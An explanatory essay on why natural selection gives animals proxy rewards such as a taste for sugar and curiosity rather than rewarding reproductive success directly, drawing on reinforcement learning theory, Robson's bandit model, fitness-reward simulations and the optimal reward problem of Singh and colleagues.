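# Why evolution installs proxy rewards instead of fitness: the optimal-reward argument

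## Fitness, reward and learning

Small children who taste sugar want more of it without being taught to. The review *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* reports that newborns respond to the taste of sucrose with a pleased, laughing expression. The usual evolutionary explanation, which *Preferences for Salty and Sweet Tastes Are Elevated* sets out, is that a liking for sweetness drew children to mothers' milk and fruit when calories were scarce. This explanation depends on reproduction, because children who ate well were more likely to grow up and have children themselves. But the child wants the sweetness and has no notion of descendants.

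Natural selection acts on how many descendants animals leave, but animals learn from signals such as thirst, pain, fear and curiosity. One explanation for this mismatch, the optimal-reward argument, combines ideas from evolutionary biology and the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward.

### What selection acts on

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring then become more common, without any planning or foresight.

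Biologists call the quantity that selection acts on *fitness*, which here means expected reproductive success, in the statistical sense of an average over all possible outcomes. Identical twins therefore have the same fitness even if lightning kills one before it breeds. Fitness also depends on surroundings, so a thick coat may raise it in the Arctic and lower it in a desert. In computer simulations of evolution, where nothing has to breed, fitness instead means the score by which the experimenter judges a whole simulated lifetime, such as the amount of food eaten.

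An animal's relatives carry copies of many of its genes, so counting only its own offspring misses some of the ways it can pass those genes on. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined *inclusive fitness*, which also counts an individual's effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness (one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a first cousin). Suppose an animal gives up one offspring and thereby lets a full sister raise three extra. Its inclusive fitness falls by 1 for the lost offspring and rises by 3 × ½ = 1.5 for the sister's, a net gain of half an offspring. Selection can favour this kind of help, which is how it can produce worker honeybees, who leave reproduction to their mother.

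### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement learning* means improving by trial and error, guided by a score. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto (2012), a founder of the modern field, connects its simplest methods to an idea from animal psychology, Edward Thorndike's "Law of Effect" of 1911. The law held that an animal grows more likely to repeat an action if something satisfying follows it. Computer scientists turned this into a mathematical problem. A learner, which they call the agent, goes through a series of time steps. At each step it senses the state it is in, acts, and receives a number.

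That number is the *reward*, and the *reward function* is the rule that computes it from what the learner senses or does. A negative reward works as a penalty. In many problems the reward is nearly always zero, because a nonzero reward comes only at the end of a long run of actions. The learner adjusts its *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

The learner does not simply grab the largest reward on offer now. It tries to maximise the sum of the rewards still to come, and in most versions of the theory later rewards count for less. This is *discounting*. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the learner's target is

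r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that lies a hundred steps further off counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward a thousand steps further off for almost nothing.

Since most of that sum lies in the future, the learner has to predict it. A *value function* is the learned prediction of how much discounted reward to expect from each state onward. A state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value because it leads to states that do.

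A three-stage walk shows how the prediction forms. A child goes from a garden gate to a path and then to a plum tree. Eating a plum gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and γ is 0.9. All values start at zero. On leaving each place, the child resets that place's value to the reward received there plus 0.9 times the current value of the next place. The walk ends at the tree, so the tree's value is just the reward for the plum.

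| | Gate | Path | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first walk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After walk 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first walk, only the tree's value changes, rising to 1 when the child gets the plum. On the second, the step from path to tree still brings no plum, but it leads to a place worth 1, so the path becomes worth 0.9. On the third, the gate becomes worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and after that the values stop changing. (Practical learners move each value only part of the way towards its new figure, so they take longer to reach the same values.) If a second path leads from the gate to a compost heap worth 0, the child at the gate now has a reason to choose the plum path, although neither the gate nor the path has ever given a reward.

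*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome, and value functions are one of the main tools for solving it. Barto's example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which could in effect reward an early move immediately, long before the win that the move helped to set up. In the simple version above, credit travels back one step per walk.

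### Primary and secondary reward

The plum is a *primary reward* because the child did not have to learn to find it rewarding. The gate and the path have become *secondary rewards*, attractive because they predict a primary one. The jingle of an ice-cream van works in the same way. Psychologists can tell the two apart by what happens when the pairing stops. If the van keeps playing its jingle but never sells ice cream again, the jingle stops being attractive, whereas the taste of sugar stays rewarding without being paired with anything else.

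Psychologists once disputed which motives are built in and which are learned. Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the field in the 1940s, recognised a few primary *drives*, or built-in motivations, among them hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. He held that animals acquire every other motive from these through learning. Some animal behaviour did not fit this theory. Under some conditions hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats would cross electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

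In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues class curiosity and play as primary rewards, alongside food. A primary reward in this sense is unlearned, but need not be tied to a bodily need. A follower of Hull could argue that exploring became a secondary reward because it had led to food in the past, but the paper reviews two findings against this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. The opportunity to explore also remains rewarding without being paired again with food or drink, whereas a secondary reward would fade.

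### Where the reward signal comes from

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows the agent and the environment as separate boxes, with reward coming from the environment. This is harmless for a program that plays backgammon, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call it "seriously misleading" for animals in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, the paper that introduced the optimal-reward framework. Sugar, for example, contains no reward signal. Its molecules touch receptors on the tongue, nerves send signals to the brain, and the brain produces the reward signal used in learning, through systems such as the dopamine system.

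Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the animal. The internal environment is everything inside the animal except the learning system, such as muscles, hormones and blood sugar. It also includes what they call the critic, the machinery that computes the reward signal. The agent is now only the component of the child that learns from reward. It issues decisions, which muscles turn into actions.

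In the redrawn picture, the critic's output can depend on the body's condition as well as on the food, which explains why the same food can be very rewarding before lunch and barely rewarding after it. The body's condition also affects behaviour directly. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When some of these rats were tested well fed, they immediately ran more slowly, without first having to discover that the food had become less enjoyable. So the "state" that a policy responds to has to include the animal's internal condition.

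Tasting sugar or having offspring, like any other event, rewards an animal only if the animal's critic turns it into a reward signal. The critic is part of the animal's anatomy. It develops under the influence of genes, it can differ between individuals, and selection can change it as it changes teeth.

The optimal-reward argument treats an animal as if it contained a reinforcement learner, which is an idealisation. Barto describes reinforcement learning as mostly a set of computational tools for artificial systems, not a set of models of animal behaviour, and notes that animals also have fixed behaviour patterns triggered by innate mechanisms. The idealisation has some support, because some of the algorithms match the activity of dopamine neurons well. But the argument applies only to learned behaviour, and only to the extent that something like a reward signal drives the learning.

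### Two processes, one inside the other

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given and does not explain where it comes from. In animals, it comes from evolution, so learning is one process of adaptation running inside another.

The inner process is learning. An animal begins life with an inherited reward function, in surroundings it does not know. Over its life it learns a value function and a policy that suit those surroundings, while its reward function stays the same. The outer process is selection. Animals with different reward functions learn different things, behave differently and leave different numbers of descendants, who inherit their reward functions. Over many generations, the reward functions that led to more descendants become common. Selection acts on learned values only indirectly, through their effects on how an animal behaves and how many descendants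 it leaves.

Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the two processes pick up different kinds of regularity. Reward functions will come to reflect what holds across all the environments a population meets, along with fixed facts about the learner's make-up, while value functions will reflect what holds in one animal's environment. Barto illustrates this with the places where animals find food. If food tends to turn up in places with certain features, generation after generation, those features may become rewarding in themselves. A particular location will not, unless it has also fed generation after generation. In the child's case, sweetness marked energy-rich food for ancestors in many places, so a built-in liking for it could arise, but each child has to learn which cupboard holds the biscuits.

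Barto draws a parallel between secondary and primary rewards. A secondary reward is attractive because it has predicted primary reward in the animal's own experience, and a primary reward is attractive because it predicted reproductive success among the animal's ancestors. Even sex is a predictor of reproductive success. Singh and colleagues place it on a continuum with childhood play because sex is more directly linked to evolutionary success, but neither is that success. The parallel breaks down when a prediction goes wrong. A child can unlearn a liking for a jingle within a summer if it no longer predicts ice cream. If sweetness stops predicting reproductive success, the child's learning does not register the change, and the liking for sweetness can change only over generations, through differences in who reproduces.

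Learning also differs from selection in that it discounts future rewards. Singh and colleagues stress that the discount factor plays no part in calculating fitness in their simulations, so the last meal of a simulated life adds as much to fitness as the first, however little weight the learner gave it in advance.

### Three claims

The optimal-reward argument comes down to three claims about this arrangement.

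One reason evolution installs proxy rewards is that an animal can't learn well from fitness alone within its lifetime. A reward function based on fitness is easy to write down. Singh and colleagues mention one that gives 1 at the birth of a child and 0 otherwise. The argument is that an animal learning only from this reward would learn too little, too late, and would leave fewer descendants than one that also enjoyed eating.

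Selection over reward functions yields *proxy rewards*, which are rewards for things that tend to lead to fitness but are not fitness. In the formal version of the argument, the best reward function is the one that gives a particular kind of learner the highest expected fitness across a range of environments, and it need not reward reproduction itself.

If drives are proxies that selection fitted to a particular learner in a particular environment, the objective that shaped them is not obvious from observing the animal. For example, a complete list of what a child enjoys would include sugar, play and being picked up, but not having descendants.

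One of these claims can be false even if another is true. Fitness might be useless as a learning signal, yet selection might have fixed behaviour directly, as it has with reflexes, instead of using reward. Or selection might produce proxy rewards that track fitness so closely that a careful observer could infer the objective from the drives.

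## Why an animal cannot learn from its own reproductive success

Researchers agree that an animal could not live well if births were its only reward, but they disagree about how strong the reason is. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Origins of domain specificity* that a human mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved, even in principle. One reason they give is that, for many of its actions, an individual cannot observe the effect on its fitness within its lifetime.

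The economist Arthur Robson makes a more modest claim than Cosmides and Tooby. An animal that judged its options by counting its offspring would have too few offspring to judge accurately, so it would make mistakes that an animal with the right tastes would avoid. A longer life or a better memory would help such an animal if only Robson is right, but not if Cosmides and Tooby are right.

### Five obstacles

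An animal has few surviving offspring to learn from. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) points out that in a population of constant size, an asexual individual has one offspring on average and a couple has two. This applies to every species if we count only offspring that live to breed. A cod can release millions of eggs, but it can't learn from the number of eggs how many will survive the first month. Even acts that can lead to births usually don't. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans has about a 2 per cent chance of producing a successful birth. If births were the only reward, a learner would get no reward from about 49 encounters in 50.

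Births also come late. The child in the garden could repeat the walk to the plum tree until credit reached the gate, but an animal grows up only once. Nothing it does before its first offspring is born, including feeding and hiding from predators, brings any reward, so a young animal of any species with this reward function has no reason to prefer eating to starving. The delay is a much smaller problem for adults that breed often. A mouse gives birth about three weeks after mating, and a value function could plausibly bridge that gap after a few litters.

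Part of an animal's inclusive fitness comes from its effects on its relatives' reproduction, which it can't sense. Cosmides and Tooby consider a woman who could help her full brother. Selection favours helping when she loses fewer than half as many offspring as he gains. But she can't tell how much to help by looking at him, and she can't find out later whether she helped too much or too little. She can't rely on her family to guide her either, because their interests differ from hers. Suppose that if she helps, she has 1 fewer child and he has 1.5 more. Her inclusive fitness falls, since half of 1.5 is 0.75. Her brother's rises, and so does that of their mother, who is equally related to both, so Cosmides and Tooby would expect both to push her to help.

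An animal also cannot observe descendants born after its death. A longer life would not solve this, since even a very old animal would still need some way to detect births among cousins it never meets. But the problem affects only part of fitness. A female mammal can perceive her own births, although a male often can't tell which young are his.

A reinforcement learner lowers the value of an action after it experiences what followed, and an animal that dies of a snake bite can't do this. Cosmides and Tooby note that an animal with a built-in caution around snakes never has to see another die of a bite. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly suggest that evolution makes people especially afraid of dangers they can't safely evaluate through experience. This obstacle exists for every species at every age, but only for mistakes that kill. An animal can learn a lot from a burn that it survives, provided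 the burn hurts. But pain is already a proxy. A reward function that rewards only births gives zero whether or not the animal was burned.

Some species, such as Pacific salmon, breed once and then die, so they can never use anything that breeding might have taught them. Animals that breed every year do not face this obstacle.

### Two diets

A made-up example shows how much the scarcity of births alone hinders learning. Suppose an animal can live on either of two diets. On the first, it has a 0.20 chance each year of producing a child that survives, and on the second the chance is 0.22. The animal never dies, remembers everything, and knows immediately whether a child will survive, but it still has to learn which diet is better.

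Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many trials of each option such a comparison needs:

16p(1 − p)/d²

In this formula, p is the average of the two chances and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from a conventional standard of proof, under which a test detects a real difference of this size 80 per cent of the time and finds a nonexistent one 5 per cent of the time. With p = 0.21 and d = 0.02, the formula gives 16 × 0.21 × 0.79 / 0.0004, or about 6,600 years on each diet.

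An animal could act on weaker evidence than a statistician would accept, but it would still often choose wrongly. If it spent ten years on each diet and then kept to whichever gave it more children, choosing at random after a tie, the trial would take twenty years and the animal would choose the better diet only about 54 per cent of the time.

Large differences are much easier to learn, because the rule divides by the square of d. If a bird has a 0.2 chance of raising a brood at one nest site and a 0.7 chance at another, the rule gives 16 seasons at each, and even one lost brood is useful evidence. Birds of several species are more likely to change sites after a brood fails. So an animal can learn something from its own breeding when the effect is large and the result comes quickly, but it can't learn about a 10 per cent difference between diets this way.

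Suppose instead that a taste for the better diet is heritable. Animals with the taste leave 10 per cent more surviving offspring than the others (0.22 against 0.20). In the simplest model, a large haploid population where each individual has a single copy of every gene, the ratio of animals with the taste to animals without it grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. For the taste to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, this ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. That takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96 generations, which is about 2,400 years at 25 years per generation.

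No animal in this population finds out which diet is better. Selection works here because it pools the results of many lives. If the population has 10,000 members with 20 fertile years each, the first 100 animals with the taste spend a combined 2,000 years on the better diet in one generation. By the fourth generation the total has passed 6,600 years. Cosmides and Tooby describe selection as "counting up" the results of alternative designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations. Nothing has to observe or remember these results, because they accumulate as a change in the share of animals with the taste.

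Selection also fails when there are too few animals to average over. In a population of 100, a 1 per cent difference is a single animal. A gene that starts in one animal and gives a 10 per cent advantage still dies out by chance more than four times in five.

### Robson's bandit

The better diet in this example has to stay better for about 2,400 years. Many useful facts, such as which valley has more game this year, change far too quickly for selection to adapt animals to them. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models an animal that has to learn such facts for itself.

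The model is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms without knowing what either tends to yield. Trying both means sometimes using the worse arm, but a player who settles too early may settle on that one. In Robson's version, each arm yields varying amounts of consumption, such as food, and each level of consumption produces offspring at a certain average rate. The link between food and offspring has held for many generations, but what each arm yields is new to the individual.

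Robson gives the animal a *utility function*, the economist's term for a rule that scores outcomes, to serve as a primary reward. It scores each level of consumption by the expected offspring that go with it. The philosopher Vromen describes the simple rule the animal then follows in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The animal first alternates between the arms and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. Once the total passes a preset threshold, it stays with the leading arm permanently.

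Robson shows that this is enough for evolutionary success when the animal makes many choices, whatever the two arms yield. Conversely, he proves that any rule that succeeds for all possible arms must produce the same choices as if it contained exactly this utility function.

An animal that ignored food and chose between arms by counting the offspring each one brought would sometimes choose the wrong arm, because one animal has few offspring. Robson (2001) calls this a "small sample problem" in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, his survey of the field. The inherited utility function avoids this problem by substituting the experience of many individuals for the experience of one.

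Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the reverse probabilities. An animal tries each option once, commits to the one that did better, and picks at random after a tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A tie also has probability 4/9, and half of ties lead the animal to A. So it settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and on B, the lower-yielding option, with probability 1/3.

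An animal with a built-in preference for A always chooses A and averages 5/3 offspring from that choice. An animal that learns by experimenting chooses A with probability 2/3, so it averages 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9. Leaving aside any offspring from the trials, the first type grows about 7 per cent faster per generation and eventually takes over.

Food is a better signal than offspring because it comes much more often. In another invented example, trips to one valley find food 50 per cent of the time and trips to another 60 per cent. By the statisticians' rule, an animal would need about 400 trips to each valley to tell them apart, which would take a little over five months at five trips a day. The animal would still have to know that food is worth having, and it inherits this knowledge as a taste for food. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) says it would be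 "expensive and pointless" for each individual to work out the effect of food on fitness by itself.

Animals can solve bandit problems when the reward is food. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to gain information and came within 5 per cent of the highest reward that theory allows.

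Vromen doubts that early humans faced anything like the repeated bandit problem in Robson's model, and says Robson offers no evidence that they did. He thinks that keeping a running total would overload the memory of an animal with other things to attend to. A simpler rule would be to stay with an arm after a satisfying result and switch after a disappointing one, but an animal following that rule might never stop switching. Vromen also objects that Robson assumes the utility function when he should explain how it arose.

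The great tits weaken the objection about memory, since the birds somehow came close to the best payoff. The objection about origins is fair, because Robson's model shows that a utility for food would spread once some animals had it and could learn from it, but not how it first appeared. The small-sample argument doesn't depend on either point, since it requires only that animals have few offspring and find food often.

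### How much selection can learn

The information a population can gain through selection is also limited, and several researchers have tried to measure the limits in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Roughly speaking, if every animal leaves two young and selection removes the less suited half, the population gains one bit about what suits its environment.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that a population can gain at most one bit of information per generation, assuming that it takes one generation to double. Worden proposed a similar limit in 1995 and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He says it applies with or without sex. In a model by the physicist David MacKay, in which individuals compete, sexual populations can gain information much faster. Worden accepts that his argument is not a rigorous proof and that both results depend on the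 choice of model, but he calls MacKay's assumption that the effects of genes on fitness add up "absurd". One bit per generation is best treated as a rough guide.

The spread of the taste for the better diet is far below this limit. Spreading a variant from 1 per cent of a population to nearly all of it amounts to about 6.6 bits, because 100 is about 2 to the power 6.6. Over 96 generations, that is 0.07 bits per generation. If the human line gained a full bit every generation since it split from the chimpanzee line, it has gained roughly 260,000 bits, assuming 6.5 million years and 25 years per generation. That is about 32 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

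The total information that selection has stored over all of evolution is much larger, but hard to measure. Peck and Waxman (2025) begin with a naive estimate in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* A human genome takes about 700 megabytes to write down, and small changes in at least 7 per cent of it typically reduce fitness. This suggests that selection has stored at least 49 megabytes of information, enough for the text of about 80 books.

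This estimate is unreliable because it assumes that if changing a site does harm, selection must have chosen what is there. That assumption is false in one standard model, where every site in the genome alters the effects of every other. In that model, a random genome of 5 million sites stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because by then any single further change makes it worse. The naive method would attribute 10 million bits to selection, although almost the whole sequence is still random.

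These limits favour rewards over detailed instructions. Robson compares two ways to determine which of two foods an animal chooses. Evolution could fix the right choice for every pair separately, or it could give each food a utility and let the animal pick the higher one. With 100 foods, the first method needs 4,950 settings, while the second needs 100, plus some machinery for comparing them. If selection gains information slowly, the utilities are far easier to evolve, and animals can use them in situations their ancestors never met.

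### A reward that coincides with fitness

One possible reply to this argument is to build the reward function that animals lack and see whether a learner can use it. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) tried this in a simulated world in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*.

Their reward counts copies of genes. At each time step, an agent receives

r = Σⱼ k(i, j)

where i is the agent itself, j runs over every agent alive, and k is the fraction of genes that the two share. An agent counts itself as 1. If it has one living clone and one living relative that shares half its genes, it receives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. On its last step, it also gets credit for the future, in the form of the discounted total of what its surviving relatives would have earned it at every step after its death. The program estimates this sum from the relatives' own predictions of future reward. The match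 with fitness is close but not perfect, because discounting makes distant descendants count for less.

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares, some of which grow food. An agent eats one unit of food per step, can breed between the ages of 5 and 40, and lives for at most 50 steps. It can also attack its neighbours, and if it kills one, it takes half the victim's food. In the simpler version, five founders reproduce by cloning, so any two agents share either all their genes or none.

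The agents learned in four stages. They first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then became good enough at gathering food to reproduce, which filled the world with relatives, and they killed many of their own family. In the third stage, they recognised their kin and mostly spared them. In the fourth, agents too old to breed let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their food and helped the family's genes. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family, that family became smaller.

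The agents that learned from reward also formed larger populations and lived longer than agents trained with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries random variations of a neural network and shifts towards the ones that score best. When the best families from both methods shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly went extinct. This is weak evidence that learning from fitness beats evolution in general, because CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which the competitors are also learning. But the results leave little doubt that a learner can learn from a fitness reward. In a harder version with sexual reproduction and 32 genes per agent, the founders' genes also survived better as training went on.

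Animals lack several things that made this reward possible. The program reads every agent's genome and computes its kinship with every other living agent, including those out of sight. It also rewards an agent for descendants that live after its death. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is "given by God" and could exist only in a simulation. The agents can sense the kinship of those nearby, the size of their own family and the total number of agents alive.

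Another difference is that the learner does not die. An agent lives for at most 50 steps, but the neural network that controls it continues after its death and also controls its relatives. In the sexual version, a single network controls every agent. The program runs 400 copies of the world at once, and the networks learn from every agent in all of them, including from mistakes that kill the agent. So the simulation gets around the small-sample problem the same way selection does, by pooling very many lives.

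Even with these advantages, the researchers sometimes switched to a proxy to speed up training. This "sugary" reward is based on the food that an agent and its relatives collect. They explain that the fitness reward is delayed because a family that is bad at finding food takes a while to starve. With the fitness reward alone, the larger networks went through the same four stages, but more slowly and less evenly.

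### Impossible, or too slow

These results count against the strongest version of Cosmides and Tooby's argument. Cosmides and Tooby hold that a general-purpose learner has no single measure of success to learn from, because what counts as a mistake differs from one part of life to another. For example, people should avoid their relatives when choosing a mate but not when deciding whom to help. But the agents on the grid used one measure, the number of copies of their genes, to learn to forage, fight, spare their kin and sacrifice themselves. The grid is far simpler than human life, so the results do not show that a general-purpose mind could have evolved. They do show that a single measure of success can exist, and that the difficulty for an animal is getting access to it.

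Cosmides and Tooby come close to this view themselves. They write that only evolutionary biologists, "Divine Beings" or natural selection could assess many of the effects of an action on fitness, and Abrantes and colleagues in effect acted as the Divine Beings. Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a general-purpose learner faces too many alternatives to evaluate in the time it has, which is again an argument about speed.

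An animal cannot, even in principle, learn from some of what determines its fitness. However long it lives, it can't sense births among relatives it never meets or events after its own death, and it can't learn from the mistake that kills it. It could learn from the rest, including its own surviving young, but this learning is too slow for a short-lived animal. The simulations by Singh and colleagues, in which agents with fitness-based rewards did poorly, are consistent with this second limit.

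The need for proxies should therefore shrink as animals live longer and give birth more often, or if they begin life knowing more. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about its descendants.

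## The optimal reward problem

Real animals understand the world imperfectly, so the rewards that suit them best depend on their abilities and limits. In 2009, Singh and colleagues formalized this idea as the problem of finding the reward function that leads to the highest fitness for a particular learner, given the range of environments where it might live.

### The definition

We can give every symbol a value using an imaginary squirrel that lives for one year. In autumn it finds a nut, which it can eat immediately or bury. If it eats the nut, it raises one surviving offspring. If it buries the nut and digs it up in winter, when other food is scarce, it raises two. But in one valley out of five, jays steal every buried nut, and a squirrel that buried its nut raises none. The squirrel knows what eating and burying feel like, but it cares only about the next reward, so its discount factor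 γ is 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | The squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, meaning everything about the learner except its reward function | A squirrel with γ = 0 |
| R_A | The reward functions that this agent could have | 1 for eating in autumn, 2 for eating in winter, and a bonus b of any size for burying |
| P | How common each environment E is | Four valleys in five have no jays |
| h | The history of one life, meaning everything the agent senses and does | Buried the nut, dug it up, ate it |
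| F(h) | The fitness of that life | 2 |

The optimal reward function, r*, is then

r* = arg max over r in R_A of the mean of F(h), where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for agent A living in environment E with reward function r. "Arg max" means the choice of r that makes mean fitness largest. To find r* by brute force, a programmer would give the agent one reward function, draw an environment, let the agent live its life there and record its fitness. The programmer would repeat this many times and average the results, then do the same for every other reward function and keep the one with the highest average.

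With no bonus, eating gives an immediate reward of 1 and burying gives 0, so the squirrel eats the nut and has a fitness of 1 in every valley. With a bonus above 1, it buries the nut, and its expected fitness is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. The optimal reward function therefore rewards burying, which produces no offspring by itself. Any bonus above 1 works equally well, so the problem has many solutions.

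The definition applies widely because Singh and colleagues require only that the agent use its reward function to search for good behaviour and that time pass in steps. Fitness can be any rule that assigns a number to a whole life. They leave open how r* is found. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses almost the same formula to describe the problem engineers face when writing rewards for simulated robots.

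In biology, taking the mean makes sense when individuals of the same generation live in different environments, like the squirrels in their separate valleys. If jays instead came to every valley in the same year, one year in five, squirrels that always bury would still average 1.6 offspring, but the first jay year would wipe them out.

### Never worse, by definition

A fitness-based reward function, in this framework, is one whose rewards over a whole life add up to the fitness of that life. The squirrel has one when b = 0. Singh and colleagues require R_A to include this function, which they write as r_F, and an inequality follows immediately:

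mean fitness with r* ≥ mean fitness with r_F

This is true for the same reason that the tallest pupil in a class is at least as tall as any other. No experiment could refute it, and it is not evidence that animals have proxy rewards. Experiments can show whether the gain is greater than zero, how large it is and what r* looks like. The squirrel gains 0.6 offspring from the bonus, but a different animal might gain nothing.

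The optimal reward function can rank two outcomes in the opposite order from their fitness value. Suppose a bird lives for 80 days and can get 1 unit of fitness a day from worms. Fish would bring 3 units a day, but the bird would first have to spend 60 days learning to catch them, getting nothing in that time. Over its life, it can get 80 units from worms or 3 × 20 = 60 from fish. The bird therefore does best with a reward function that makes fish unattractive, even though a fish is worth more than a worm. In a simulation for the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) found that for some lifespans the best reward function similarly penalised the more valuable food.

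The inequality holds only on average across P. In the valley with jays, the squirrel with the bonus has no offspring, while a squirrel with the fitness-based reward has one. The inequality also does not apply to environments outside P, so the old r* would become a handicap if jays spread to most valleys.

It also depends on r_F being available to the agent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, studied which goals a reward function can express. Any score for whole histories can be paid out step by step, if the reward at each step is the change in the score:

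reward for step t after history h = F(h followed by t) − F(h)

These rewards add up to F, apart from a constant, but the agent may have to remember its entire past to compute them. If fitness counted the different valleys in which an animal had left young, for example, the reward for a birth would depend on where all the earlier births took place. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward. They prove that a reward based only on the latest experience can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five conditions. Four are standard. The one they add is roughly that putting the same event before two possible futures scales the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the event.

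Real animals can't fully sense their inclusive fitness, so if F is inclusive fitness, r_F lies outside R_A and the inequality doesn't apply. This hardly weakens the case for proxy rewards, since any reward function such an animal could have would be a proxy. But that follows from the animal's inability to fully sense its fitness, and the formula adds nothing to the explanation.

### What the reward function can store

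Singh and colleagues expect rewards and learned values to reflect different things because of the order of events in the formula. Selection sets r before the environment is drawn, and learning begins only afterwards. The reward function can therefore reflect winter, which comes to every valley. Since jays come to only some valleys, they are better left to learning, if the squirrel is able to learn about them.

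The agent A is also the same in every draw, so r* can compensate for the agent's weaknesses. The squirrel needs its bonus as much because it disregards the future as because winter comes. A squirrel that planned ahead would bury its nut without a bonus, and in a valley with jays the bonus would only harm it.

This division of labour depends on P. If every squirrel lived in the same valley, the reward function could reward sitting under one particular oak. Sorg points out that a range of environments is mathematically equivalent to a single environment that begins with a random draw. The reward function therefore can't store anything that still depends on that draw when the animal is born.

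*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) questions how cleanly these levels separate in animals. It draws on Darwinian neurodynamics, a theory that a process like natural selection also operates inside the brain during a single life. But the paper still accepts the logical distinction between goals that operate across generations and those that operate within a lifetime. The formula requires only this distinction, because A can learn by any method, including one that resembles selection.

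### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Engineers were adding extra rewards to speed up learning long before 2009, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist, built by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, that rode in circles because it received a small reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away from it.

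Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential works like height on a hill. With little or no discounting, the cyclist pays back on the way down whatever it earned on the way up, so riding in a loop earns nothing. With discounting, the terms still cancel. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the added rewards come to

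[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels. Over a long life, the term for the final state shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore shifts the total for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing else about the environment.

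This kind of shaping can still make learning much faster. The child on the way to the plum tree needed three walks to learn the garden gate's correct value of 0.81. Suppose the potential of each place is its correct value, which is 0.9 for the path and 0 for the compost heap. Going from the gate to the path now gives an added reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while going to the compost heap gives 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81, so the child learns immediately that the compost heap is a mistake.

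Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these added rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial values already include the potentials. The child would learn as if born expecting something good at the end of the path. The two learners also behave the same under a broad class of methods for choosing actions, although *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for equal effects on learning unrealistically strict. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that starting values also affect whether shaping helps at all. If the child began by expecting far worse than −0.81 from every step, the compost heap would seem better than expected, and the child might keep going back to it.

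Singh and colleagues argue that shaping can't do everything that evolved rewards do. The influence of shaping fades as experience overwrites a learner's starting values, but animals don't lose their curiosity in this way. A more serious limitation is that leaving the best policy unchanged is of little use if the agent can't find that policy, or if the policy it judges best is bad for its fitness.

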